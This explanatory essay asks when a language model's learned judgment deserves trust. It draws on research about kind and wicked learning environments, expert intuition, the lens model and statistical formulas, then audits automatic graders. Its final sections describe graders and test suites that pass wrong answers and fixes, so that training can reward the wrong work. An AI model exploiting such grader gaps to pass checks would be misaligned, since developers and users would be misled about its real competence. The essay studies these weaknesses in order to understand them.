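# When to trust a model's learned judgment: kind and wicked training environments

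## What makes an expert's intuition trustworthy, and how models acquire judgment

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*, as a way to tell when people's intuitions are likely to be accurate. A kind environment gives plentiful, accurate feedback and matches the situation in which people later use what they learned. In a wicked environment, the feedback is missing or misleading, or the environment differs systematically from the later situation.

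The same distinction now comes up in discussions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models make many judgments that nobody checks one by one, such as which bug to fix first or whether a contract clause is risky. A model's learned judgment here means its tendency to give one answer or choice over another without a check of that particular case. Mathematics and programming are verifiable domains, meaning that a machine can easily check answers during training, using an answer key in mathematics and tests in programming. Ethics, long projects and most strategic advice have few such checks or none.

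If the psychologists' reasoning also applies to models, a model's judgment deserves trust only where its training supplied reliable regularities and good feedback. This idea appeals to anyone who must decide whether to act on an answer without checking it, because they can examine those training conditions beforehand.

### Intuition as recognition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when professionals' intuitions can be trusted. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgment failed, while Klein had studied people who decide well under pressure and promoted reliance on expert intuition. They expected to disagree on many issues but mostly did not.

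In 1986 Klein and two colleagues studied how fire commanders choose a course of action when they have no time to compare alternatives. Commanders usually thought of a single option, imagined carrying it out, and adjusted it if they saw a problem. They considered another only if they could not fix the first. The researchers had expected them to weigh two options. Commanders drew the option from patterns they had learned over more than a decade. Earlier researchers had found something similar in chess, and estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight.

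The other standard case is a study by Beth Crandall and a colleague of neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. The researchers then went through specific incidents with them and listed the cues they had noticed. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

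Kahneman and Klein explain both cases with a definition from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information contains the answer. On this account, the nurse's feeling about an infant is much like noticing that a friend looks tired.

Kahneman and Klein argue that if intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only when the environment contains valid cues and the judge has had an adequate opportunity to learn them. Cues are valid to the extent that they correlate with the outcomes the judge wants to know. An adequate opportunity means prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". The judge need not be able to name the cues, just as a small child can tell dogs from cats without being able to explain how.

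Kahneman and Klein rate medicine and firefighting as environments of fairly high validity, and rate the validity of predicting individual share prices as close to zero. A burning building probably shows signs before it collapses, and a sick infant probably shows signs before the illness becomes obvious. Public information that predicts the price of a particular share is much less likely to exist, because traders would have acted on it and the price would already reflect it. If there are no such cues, years of practice cannot teach a trader to recognize them. A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as high-validity because a skilled player reliably finds better bets, even though that player still loses many hands.

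An expert may have real skill at some tasks in a profession and none at others that look similar. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and regard it as the rule. It is hard for observers to detect, and also for the experts themselves, since the analyst may feel as sure about the shares as about the firm.

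### Kind and wicked environments

An environment can also teach the wrong lesson. Hogarth borrows an example from the medical author Lewis Thomas about a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its first stages. The physician believed that the tongue's appearance revealed the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction. His predictions were invariably right because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them.

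This physician learned from outcomes that his own actions produced, and those outcomes gave him no information about patients he had not touched. By the usual standards his feedback was excellent, since it was plentiful and confirmed his judgment every time. The domain was also valid, because typhoid does have early signs.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the idea more precise. They separate the learning setting (L), where a person acquires information, from the target setting (T), where the person uses it to make a prediction or choice. An environment is kind to the extent that the elements of L match those of T. In their running example, a personnel manager has used a test to select staff and has seen high scorers do well in the job. This experience supports a prediction about the next applicant only if that applicant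 resembles the earlier ones. It may also mislead the manager, for instance because the firm never hired low scorers and so never saw how they would have performed, or because it gave its hires excellent mentors. The paper sorts such cases into six kinds of match and mismatch.

Under this definition, an environment is still kind if the test predicts performance only loosely, as long as the looseness is random. Hogarth and colleagues concede that predictions can be worse in a very noisy kind environment than in a mildly wicked one. The difference matters because a larger sample reduces random error but may not reduce a systematic mismatch, as with the typhoid physician, who would only have become more confident after seeing a thousand more patients.

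Some evidence suggests that people judge better when someone deliberately makes the environment kind. Hogarth and Soyer let participants watch simulated outcomes one after another, and the participants became quite accurate on probability problems that people typically get wrong. Developers who build practice environments for a model do something similar on a far larger scale.

Both papers present their conditions as necessary but don't claim they are sufficient. Hogarth and colleagues write that a kind environment is necessary for accurate intuitive judgment, and that any errors that remain in one must come from the person, who may, for example, combine the information badly. Kahneman and Klein likewise describe high validity and good opportunities to learn as necessary. They add that where both are present, skill "will eventually develop in individuals of sufficient talent". That is closer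 to a guarantee, but it covers only people with enough talent, and not every dedicated chess player has enough to become a grandmaster.

So failing either condition is a reason to withhold trust, but passing only removes that reason. An intuition from a wicked environment may still be correct. Kahneman and Klein allow that untrained hunches are often useful and that people without skill are sometimes lucky. But the success of such a hunch is no reason to rely on the next one.

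### How a language model gets its judgment

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its learned judgment lies in those probabilities. When asked whether a contract clause is risky, the model is more likely to answer "yes" than "no", or the reverse, because training set its weights to make that answer more probable.

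In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI who formerly worked on Tesla's Autopilot, sets out the stages of training in order. The first is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of human text and the training program slightly adjusts the weights after each error. This is a very kind environment for learning to predict text, because the model gets an immediate and exact correction at every token. But the correction depends only on what somebody wrote next, not on whether the writer was right, so the model gets as much credit for predicting a common mistake as for predicting a common truth.

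After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on sample answers, which is more imitation, and then use preference training. People, or sometimes another model, compare outputs, and training adjusts the weights towards the kind of output they chose. Karpathy lists the version with human judges as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Preference training can cover questions that have no answer key, such as how to console someone or word a refusal. The feedback records which output a judge preferred, so its quality depends on how often the judge prefers the better one.

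The most recent stage is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model makes attempts at a problem, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The grader is whatever does the scoring, in this stage or in preference training. It may be an answer key, a test suite, a proof checker, a person or another model.

Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle that asks for the price of a ball when a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind first is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard get it wrong. Suppose a developer adds this problem to a training set with the key "5 cents", and the model writes eight attempts. Six end in 10 cents, while the other two add up the prices before answering and end in 5. The grader, a few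 lines of code that compare the final answer with the key, gives the two correct attempts a 1 and the other six a 0.

In a common version of the method, the training program subtracts the average score, here 0.25, from each attempt's score, so a correct attempt counts +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. The program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable. Over many thousands of problems, a habit such as adding up the prices first becomes more likely, although nobody wrote a rule for it. Karpathy describes the result as strategies that "look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

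This feedback is prompt, plentiful and mostly accurate, and it comes nearest to the conditions under which a chess player learns. It is also coarse, because the whole attempt receives one number. If a correct attempt contains a foolish step that did no harm, training strengthens that step too. Karpathy complained, in remarks reported by the newsletter Understanding AI, that the method amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw", since one verdict may have to cover thousands of tokens of reasoning. A person can often find the line where they went wrong. Hogarth describes a kind environment as one that links outcomes directly to the actions that produced them, and even mathematics training falls somewhat short of that.

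Karpathy calls the fine-tuning and preference stages relatively thin and short. Training against automatic checks can run much longer, he says, because the reward functions are "objective (non-gameable)". "Non-gameable" is a strong claim, since a faulty program can pass a test suite. He credits training against automatic checks with most of the capability progress in 2025, and says it took up computing power that laboratories had originally meant for pretraining.

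According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the wave began with OpenAI's o1, trained on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. *The State Of LLMs 2025* also describes the method as used mainly in those two fields. Epoch AI notes that laboratories have since widened the range of tasks, and cites a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on practice environments. The range of work that can be checked in training is therefore changing, so a list of verifiable domains goes out of date.

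### The claim as applied to AI

In *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025), Schaun Wheeler and Olivier Jeunen of the company Aampe apply Hogarth's terms to language models and conclude that "LLMs have no way to successfully navigate wicked learning environments." The paper is a five-page position piece and reports no experiment.

Wheeler and Jeunen liken a language model to human procedural memory, which automates repeated tasks such as playing a piano piece. Training fixes the patterns in the model's weights, which don't change afterwards. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone puts it back into the prompt. Retraining on new data is expensive and tends to damage older skills, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Wheeler and Jeunen describe wicked environments as having shifting rules and sparse or ambiguous feedback, so an agent in one has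 to keep learning.

Their example is a shop's chatbot that can find navy blue shirts on request. A customer who leaves abruptly after seeing its recommendations may be dissatisfied, distracted or undecided. The chatbot has no record of earlier sessions, so it can't work out what such exits usually mean. They propose adding a separate learning module that tries different approaches on users, keeps rival hypotheses about what each user wants, and updates them as results come in. The language model would then only put the module's conclusions into words.

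Even if all of this is right, it does not establish the claim about trust, which concerns how good the feedback was during training. Wheeler and Jeunen argue from what a model cannot learn after training. A model could have perfect memory and still have learned from a misleading grader. If a task stays the same from day to day, even a model without memory could have sound judgment about it.

Their account of wickedness also differs from Hogarth's later one. Hogarth and colleagues treat a changing environment as kind if people can infer the pattern of change from the setting in which they learn, as they do with the seasons. Wheeler and Jeunen list healthcare diagnostics as wicked, while Kahneman and Klein place medicine among the fairly valid environments. These descriptions need not conflict, because validity is a property of the domain, while kindness depends on how someone learned it, and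 calling a whole field wicked obscures that difference.

Karpathy's argument in *Verifiability* (2025) rests on how developers grade training. He suggests that in the 1980s, one could have forecast which jobs computers would take over by asking whether a programmer could specify the task as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. With neural networks, developers set an objective and search for a network that meets it, so the forecast now depends on whether a machine can verify success. For a model to practise a task, he writes, the task must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one.

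Tasks outside that class must rely on imitation, which he considers weaker, or on what he calls the "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed". He says this is why capability is "jagged", with models improving quickly at mathematics and code but lagging at creative and strategic work.

This forecast is about the relative speed of automation, with other tasks said to "lag". It does not claim that a model's judgment is worthless outside verifiable domains. Karpathy also uses "verifiable" broadly. His examples include mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. A machine can count those minutes perfectly, but the count may have little to do with whether the videos did the viewers any good. An automatic score guarantees fast and abundant feedback, but it does not guarantee feedback about the thing one cares about, which a kind environment also needs. In a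 commentary on the essay, the publisher O'Reilly warns that verification might be harder than training the models.

By the spring of 2026 Karpathy had added a qualification. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) explains the jaggedness as some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". He attributes the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a large amount of chess data in the pretraining set. A model may therefore have had little practice in a domain even if answers there are perfectly checkable. As an example of a gap, he describes a model that can rework a codebase of 100,000 lines but, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, may recommend walking. In the same talk he says that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", for instance by having a panel of models judge a piece of writing. That makes the division between checked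 and unchecked fields considerably less sharp, but the reliability of such checks depends on how good the panel is.

The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* holds that neural networks learn most where verification is easy. One of its criteria for easy verification is low noise, meaning that the score closely tracks the quality of the solution. As support, it observes that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and have so far been solved. But it also notes that benchmarks which are hard to verify would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence because, as with Hogarth's personnel manager, the cases that might have gone the other way never entered the sample.

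Some developers design training around the psychologists' conditions for skilled intuition. *Bongard* (2026) describes a small model built for "machine intuition", meaning quick judgments without written-out reasoning. The paper cites Kahneman and Klein for the statement that expert intuition develops when experience exposes useful regularities and provides feedback, and the model's training material accordingly includes the outcomes of actions. That statement makes the conditions sound sufficient to produce skill, which is more than Kahneman and Klein said.

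Even the human evidence gives some reason to doubt that good judgment comes only from one's own practice with feedback. Crandall helped turn the cues recovered in the interviews with neonatal nurses into a training programme for newcomers. A new nurse who learns from it acquires cues that others worked out over years at the bedside. Kahneman and Klein similarly suppose that fire commanders learned partly by imagining and discussing fires. A model's pretraining text includes a great deal by people who learned their trade with good feedback, and the model may acquire some of their skill by imitating them. If so, it could judge well in a field where no grader ever scored it, and deciding whether to trust it would mean examining the writers' learning environment as well as its own.

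Kahneman and Klein wrote their conditions for trustworthy intuition with human learners in mind. They report that simple statistical formulas often beat people where cues are weak, because formulas detect faint regularities better and apply them consistently. A language model may share some of that advantage, but neither consistency nor skill learned from people helps where there are no cues.

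## Judging how predictable the domain is

Someone deciding whether to trust a model can ask, before looking at its training, whether the domain offers anything to learn. A domain has validity if the available cues are reliably associated with the outcomes one wants to judge. Discussions of AI often confuse validity with verifiability, which means that a machine can check each answer during training with little computation. A domain can have either property without the other.

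| | A machine can check answers during training | No cheap check at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Valid cues | Contest mathematics: the problem determines the answer, and a key confirms it | Infection in a newborn before the blood test: early signs exist, and the result comes later |
| Few valid cues, or dispute about them | Next month's share price: the exchange publishes the exact figure, but public information hardly predicts it | A disputed moral question: people disagree about what counts as a cue and what would count as a check |

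Even perfectly accurate feedback can't teach a model to predict outcomes if the cases contain no useful cues. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 past cases, shows the model what the public knew about each company at the time, and rewards it for correctly saying whether the share price rose over the next month. The grader makes no mistakes, but if nothing in the text distinguishes the shares that rose from those that fell, a habit that earns a reward on one case will lose one on another. The model can learn how often shares rise in general, and it may memorise what happened to particular companies, but neither helps it tell which new shares will rise.

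Nobody can confirm the nurse's suspicion about the newborn at the moment she has it, but a hospital could match old nursing notes with the blood results that came back later, and a developer could train on the pairs. Whether a domain is verifiable therefore depends partly on what records people have kept, and it can change quickly. Validity tends to change only when somebody finds a new cue or a better way to measure an old one.

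Validity also depends on what the judge can see. A nurse at the bedside sees the infant, while a language model that reads her typed notes gets only the cues she wrote down. The illness may therefore be fairly predictable for her but much less so for the model.

Kahneman and Klein admit that an environment's validity is not always easy to determine. One approach, which they apply to share prices, is to ask why cues would exist at all. Another is to see whether people improve with experience. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors. Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting was impossible because experts did no better at it than newspaper readers.

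Experts can also fail where good cues exist. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, but they often overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to a player's appearance. If past outcomes are on record, a better test of a domain's validity is to fit a simple formula to them and check how well it predicts new cases. This test can still underestimate validity, because the formula uses only the cues someone thought to quantify.

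### The lens model equation

Psychologists have a standard way to separate the predictability of a domain from the skill of the judge. In the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik, a judge cannot see the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues, as if looking through a lens. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the equation that goes with it. In its simple form it is:

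accuracy = G × Re × Rs

An admissions officer might predict applicants' later grades from two cues, their test scores and school ratings. The officer's accuracy is the correlation between the predicted and actual grades, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation, and a negative value means the officer tends to predict higher grades for applicants who later earn lower ones. To find the other terms, a researcher fits two formulas, each a weighted sum of the same cues. The grade formula predicts the actual grades, and the officer formula predicts the officer's predictions.

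- Re is the predictability of the environment. It is the correlation between the grade formula's results and the actual grades.
- Rs is the consistency of the judge. It is the correlation between the officer formula's results and the officer's real predictions. An officer who weighs the same scores differently on Monday and Friday has a low Rs.
- G is the judge's knowledge. It is the correlation between the results of the two formulas, and it is high if the officer gives each cue about the weight it deserves.

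The full equation adds the term C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²), where C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. C is above zero if the officer picks up something real that the formulas leave out, such as two cues that matter only in combination. The simple form assumes C is zero.

The table below gives four examples for a judge with good knowledge (G = 0.9). The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the judge ranks two randomly chosen cases in the right order, assuming that judgments and outcomes both follow a bell curve. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

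| Predictability (Re) | Consistency (Rs) | Accuracy | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 62% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 72% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 86% |

Because the terms multiply, a low value for any of them limits the result. The perfectly consistent judge reaches only 0.36 in the less predictable environment, while the erratic judge reaches 0.63 in the more predictable one. Even a judge with perfect consistency and perfect knowledge could not exceed an accuracy of 0.4 in the less predictable environment.

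Karelaia and Hogarth collected these statistics for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. (The abstract of the journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), gives 249 tasks.) Average accuracy was 0.55, with G at 0.81, Re at 0.79 and Rs at 0.80. If the judges had applied their own rules with perfect consistency, they would have averaged about 0.64. Most tasks were laboratory exercises, usually with only two or three cues, so the figures may differ for professional work. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* objects that earlier meta-analyses failed to correct properly for measurement error and similar flaws, which may have biased their estimates.

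Feedback on outcomes may not be enough to build good judgment. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that people improved more when they learned the outcome of each judgment, but people did improve more when someone told them how the cues relate to outcomes. The learning experiments averaged about a hundred trials, while a model in training may get many thousands, so the result may not apply to models. But in a noisy environment, one outcome is weak evidence of which cue deserved more weight, and a single score from a grader has the same weakness.

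### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every case. In 2000, Grove and colleagues compared the two methods across 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the formula did better in 63 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) drew on 67 studies and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

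The comparison is less clear in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors mostly to different thresholds for calling a result positive. A rule that flags more patients will miss fewer illnesses but raise more false alarms, so the better method depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

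Kahneman and Klein think the formulas did better than clinicians because they detected weak cues better and used them more consistently. They do not take this as proof that clinicians are incompetent. The studies did not find clinicians missing a highly valid cue that the formula used. Most of the tasks were noisy or very complex, and the formulas were often wrong too.

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) isolated the effect of using cues the same way every time. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis as psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula to the ratings without using the diagnoses. The formula therefore copied that psychologist's way of weighing the scores, without the day-to-day variation.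 He then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' results with the diagnoses.

The copy was more accurate than the psychologist in 86% of the comparisons. It was still more accurate in 72% when Goldberg built it from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46 and Rs was 0.77, which multiply to 0.24. The C term adds a little, bringing the total to roughly the 0.28 that Goldberg observed. Setting Rs to 1 raises the product to 0.31, the accuracy of the typical copy.

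Perfect consistency added only 0.03. The best possible weighting of the 11 scores reached 0.46, so most of the shortfall came from the psychologists giving the scores the wrong weights. Copying a judge preserves that kind of error. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists reached 0.35, which was better than copying one of them, partly because their individual errors cancelled out. A formula fitted to the average did slightly worse than the average itself. Neither method can correct a misconception that all the judges share, which matters for a language model because the people whose text it learns from may share one.

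Dawes argues in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that a formula can beat clinical intuition even when its weights are not optimal, for instance when it weights every cue equally.

Kahneman and Klein say that formulas have a marked advantage over people where validity is low, and again where it is so high that people do worse mainly through lapses of attention. Karelaia and Hogarth find that replacing people with formulas copied from their own judgments helps more in predictable environments. These findings are compatible because they compare people with different kinds of formula. Copying a judge removes only inconsistency, which by the equation helps more when Re is high, as in the table above. A formula fitted to real outcomes also corrects the weights. In field studies, people were also more consistent where the environment was more predictable (a correlation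 of 0.52), so an unpredictable environment reduces their consistency too.

The same data offer weaker support for the idea that people do badly in less predictable environments because they fail to find weak cues, since G had practically no correlation with predictability across all the tasks. The data better support the other part of the explanation, that people judge less consistently in these environments. A language model might share a formula's consistency.

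In a poor environment, a consistent model may deserve more trust than a person and still deserve little. Goldberg's typical formula beat the typical psychologist, but its correlation of 0.31 leaves about nine-tenths of the variation in diagnoses unexplained. The formula is the better choice of the two, but neither is accurate enough to be the sole basis for treating a patient. Kahneman and Klein recommend formulas for approving personal loans, where defaults are rare and hard to predict. A lender who makes thousands of loans can profit from predictions that are slightly better than guessing, but the same accuracy gives little protection to someone making a single irreversible decision.

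### Whether a language model is as consistent as a formula

A formula always gives the same answer for the same numbers. A language model has some of that consistency, because its weights stay fixed from case to case and it does not get bored or tired, which Goldberg blamed for clinicians' changing judgments. But its answer can still vary between runs. If a model gives "risky" a probability of 70% for a contract clause, and the program draws its answer at random from those probabilities, it will call the clause risky in about seven runs out of ten. A user can remove most of that variation by averaging many runs or by having the program always pick the most likely answer.

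Wording is harder to control because a language model takes in the phrasing of a request along with the case, while an admissions formula receives the same few numbers whatever the wording. Rephrasing can act like random noise, which lowers Rs, or change which cues the model relies on, which alters G.

The evidence on how much this matters is thin and mixed. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that language models are often more consistent than people at labelling texts. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests on language models, describes an experiment that gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a standard personality test under 2,500 combinations of instructions, item wordings, languages, answer labels and orderings, and found its answers satisfactorily consistent. Other results in the survey vary by model and by test, with GPT-4o more consistent than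 GPT-4. All of these models are now old. A personality test also has no right answers, so these results measure repeatability, not accuracy.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested newer models on a task with known answers. Four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI, and rated their confidence, under five versions of the prompt. Laubrock scored how well the ratings separated the two kinds of message, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the version. GPT-5.4 scored between 0.53 and 0.73, so with its worst version it did little better than guessing. A formula given the same cues each time would have scored the same under all five versions.

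The models' yes-or-no verdicts looked far more stable, but under every version of the prompt, each model identified at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI. The messages did contain valid cues, since human readers in a separate experiment scored 0.82 and simple word statistics also separated the two groups well.

Laubrock then applied the lens model to smaller open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. After fine-tuning and preference training, most of them treated long words, nouns and a formal style as signs of AI authorship. In these messages, those features were signs of human authorship, because the prompts had told the AI writers to sound like friends in a private group chat. One model, Qwen3, had a G of −0.61. When G is negative, a more consistent judge is wrong more often. Laubrock suggests that the models may have picked up an outdated stereotype of AI writing, but says this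 can't be tested directly with the data. Larger models may make the mistake to a lesser degree.

Another experiment in the same paper is especially relevant to noisy domains. When cues are weak, a good judge stays close to the base rate, which is how common the outcome is overall. Meehl thought that clinicians went wrong partly because they ignored it. Laubrock told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. If that share rises from a half to four-fifths, the odds quadruple, so an ideal judge would quadruple its odds for every text. The models that had only been through pretraining shifted their odds in the right direction, but only 6% to 51% as far as the ideal judge would on a logarithmic scale. After the later training stages, the models in five of the six families shifted too far, and by different amounts for different texts. This may be partly because these models tend to give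 more extreme answers in general. Still, people who include a base rate in a prompt cannot assume that the model will combine it correctly with the evidence.

A model can also make inconsistent decisions even when changes in presentation barely affect them. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026), language models and human experts assessed people's level of functioning and decided whether to grant them a disability benefit. Changing the order of the information or the type of photograph had little effect on either group's decisions. But neither group reliably granted the benefit more often when they rated functioning lower, as one would expect them to. The language models reported more intellectual humility than the experts, but their judgments were no more coherent.

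Results differ this much by task and wording, so users have good reason to measure a model's consistency on their own task. They can take a few dozen real cases, give each one to the model several times in different words, and see how often the answer changes. Goldberg considered averaging 29 clinicians inefficient because each had to judge every case, but averaging repeated runs of a model takes little effort. The gain is likely to be smaller than his, because runs of one model share the same parameters and many of the same mistakes. Users can also fit a formula to the model's answers, as Goldberg did with the clinicians', to see which cues drive them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the lens model this way to compare the weights that language models and organisations give to the same information.

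If there are good records of outcomes, it may be better to fit the formula to them and use it to make the judgment. Kahneman and Klein list strict conditions for this: confidence in the list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and little chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. When the cues are buried in text, a language model can still help by reading each file and recording whether each cue is present, so that the formula can weigh them. Karelaia and Hogarth's data give some indirect support for dividing the work this way. In tasks with more than three cues, people weighed the cues better when they had to work out the values themselves, but were more consistent when they were given the values.

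## Checking what automatic graders rewarded

Like the typhoid physician, a model can learn the wrong lesson in a predictable domain if its grader rewards the wrong work, so anyone deciding whether to trust a model's judgment about mathematics or code needs to know what its grader rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors by automatic graders and concludes that the type of error matters more to training than how often the grader errs.

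### What a pass establishes

In answer matching, a program extracts the final answer from the model's text and compares it with a key. A pass shows only that the two agree. The reasoning may still be unsound, since two mistakes can cancel out, and the key may be wrong.

These graders mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A program that compares strings may mark 0.5 wrong when the key is 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers rule-based graders accept are correct, but the graders accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. The acceptance rate also depends heavily on the settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics graders accepted between 54% and 95% of the same answers, all mathematically identical to the key. The same audit found a grader that accepted wrong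 answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger.

Unit tests run the model's program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A pass shows that the program works on those inputs, but it is little evidence that the program works on others or is well designed. This is one reason maintainers may reject code that passes. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, quote a researcher as saying that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs.

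Test suites often accept wrong programs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' measured success fell by as much as 29%. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses tests to check models' fixes for real software bugs. In 28.5% of a sample of its tasks, an automated search found a fix that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. The share for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because models are more likely to fail problems with unfair tests. OpenAI's 2026 audit of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, found faults in about 30% of 731 tasks. Developers use these benchmarks to measure models, but they build many training tasks the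 same way, from a code repository and a set of tests, so similar faults may well occur in training.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if it establishes the given formal statement. This is a much stronger guarantee than a test suite gives, but the checker does not check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. If the person translating a problem into Lean leaves out a condition, the statement may become trivial or impossible to prove. An audit of five benchmarks of formal proofs reported 4,833 possible faults, including both kinds, and confirmed 398 of them mechanically.

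All these checks are fast compared with most feedback that people get at work. Matching an answer takes a fraction of a second, while running a large test suite or checking a long proof may take minutes. The model usually gets one verdict per attempt, at the end. The number of attempts can be very large, because a program can also write the problems. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators that can produce virtually unlimited problems, with automatic graders. One training run in an experiment with this library included 128,000 graded attempts.

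However, a model learns from these attempts only if their scores differ. If all attempts at a problem fail, each one scores the average, and the training program has nothing to reinforce. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a model to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of its attempts at a task. One said developers might discard a task once the success rate reaches around 70%. Feedback is therefore plentiful only for problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for the model, and which problems those are changes as the model improves.

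### Why random errors are tolerable

Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, a the share of wrong attempts that the grader passes, and b the share of correct attempts that it fails. A correct attempt earns a reward with probability 1 − b, and a wrong one with probability a. The mean reward is therefore:

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

As long as a + b is below 1, the mean reward still rises with p, the share of attempts that are correct. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time (p = 0.2) and the grader makes each kind of error 10% of the time (a = b = 0.1). Out of 100 attempts, the grader passes 18 of the 20 correct ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. So 18 of the 26 rewarded attempts, or 69%, are correct, compared with 20% of all attempts, and training on the rewarded attempts improves the model despite the grader's errors.

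Suppose a grader passes a fraction a of wrong attempts and fails a fraction b of correct ones. If a + b exceeds 1, training makes the model worse, because wrong attempts pass more often than correct ones. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, for example, wrong attempts pass 60% of the time and correct ones only 50%. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this mathematically and tested it by training a small model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors. As they predicted, accuracy rose when a + b was below 1 and fell when it was above 1. Their theory also predicts that when a + b is below 1, errors slow learning but do not lower the accuracy the model eventually reaches.

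The theory is somewhat too optimistic. Gupta and Joshi note that at the same value of 1 − a − b (0.3), a model reached 16.0% when the grader's errors were mostly false fails and 14.6% when they were mostly false passes. With an accurate grader, it reached 20.8%. Real training runs also stop when the budget runs out, so a delay can become a permanent loss. In one experiment, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the training questions, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. With accurate verdicts, it reached 75.9%. But one of Meta's Llama models, of similar size, collapsed when they reversed 30% of the verdicts.

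The formula makes the strong assumption that a grader's errors depend only on whether the attempt is correct, and not on anything else in it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), who derive the formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, acknowledge that real errors can depend on content. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has a similar limit. It studies unit tests with random errors and states that its controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

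### One kind of wrong solution that always passes

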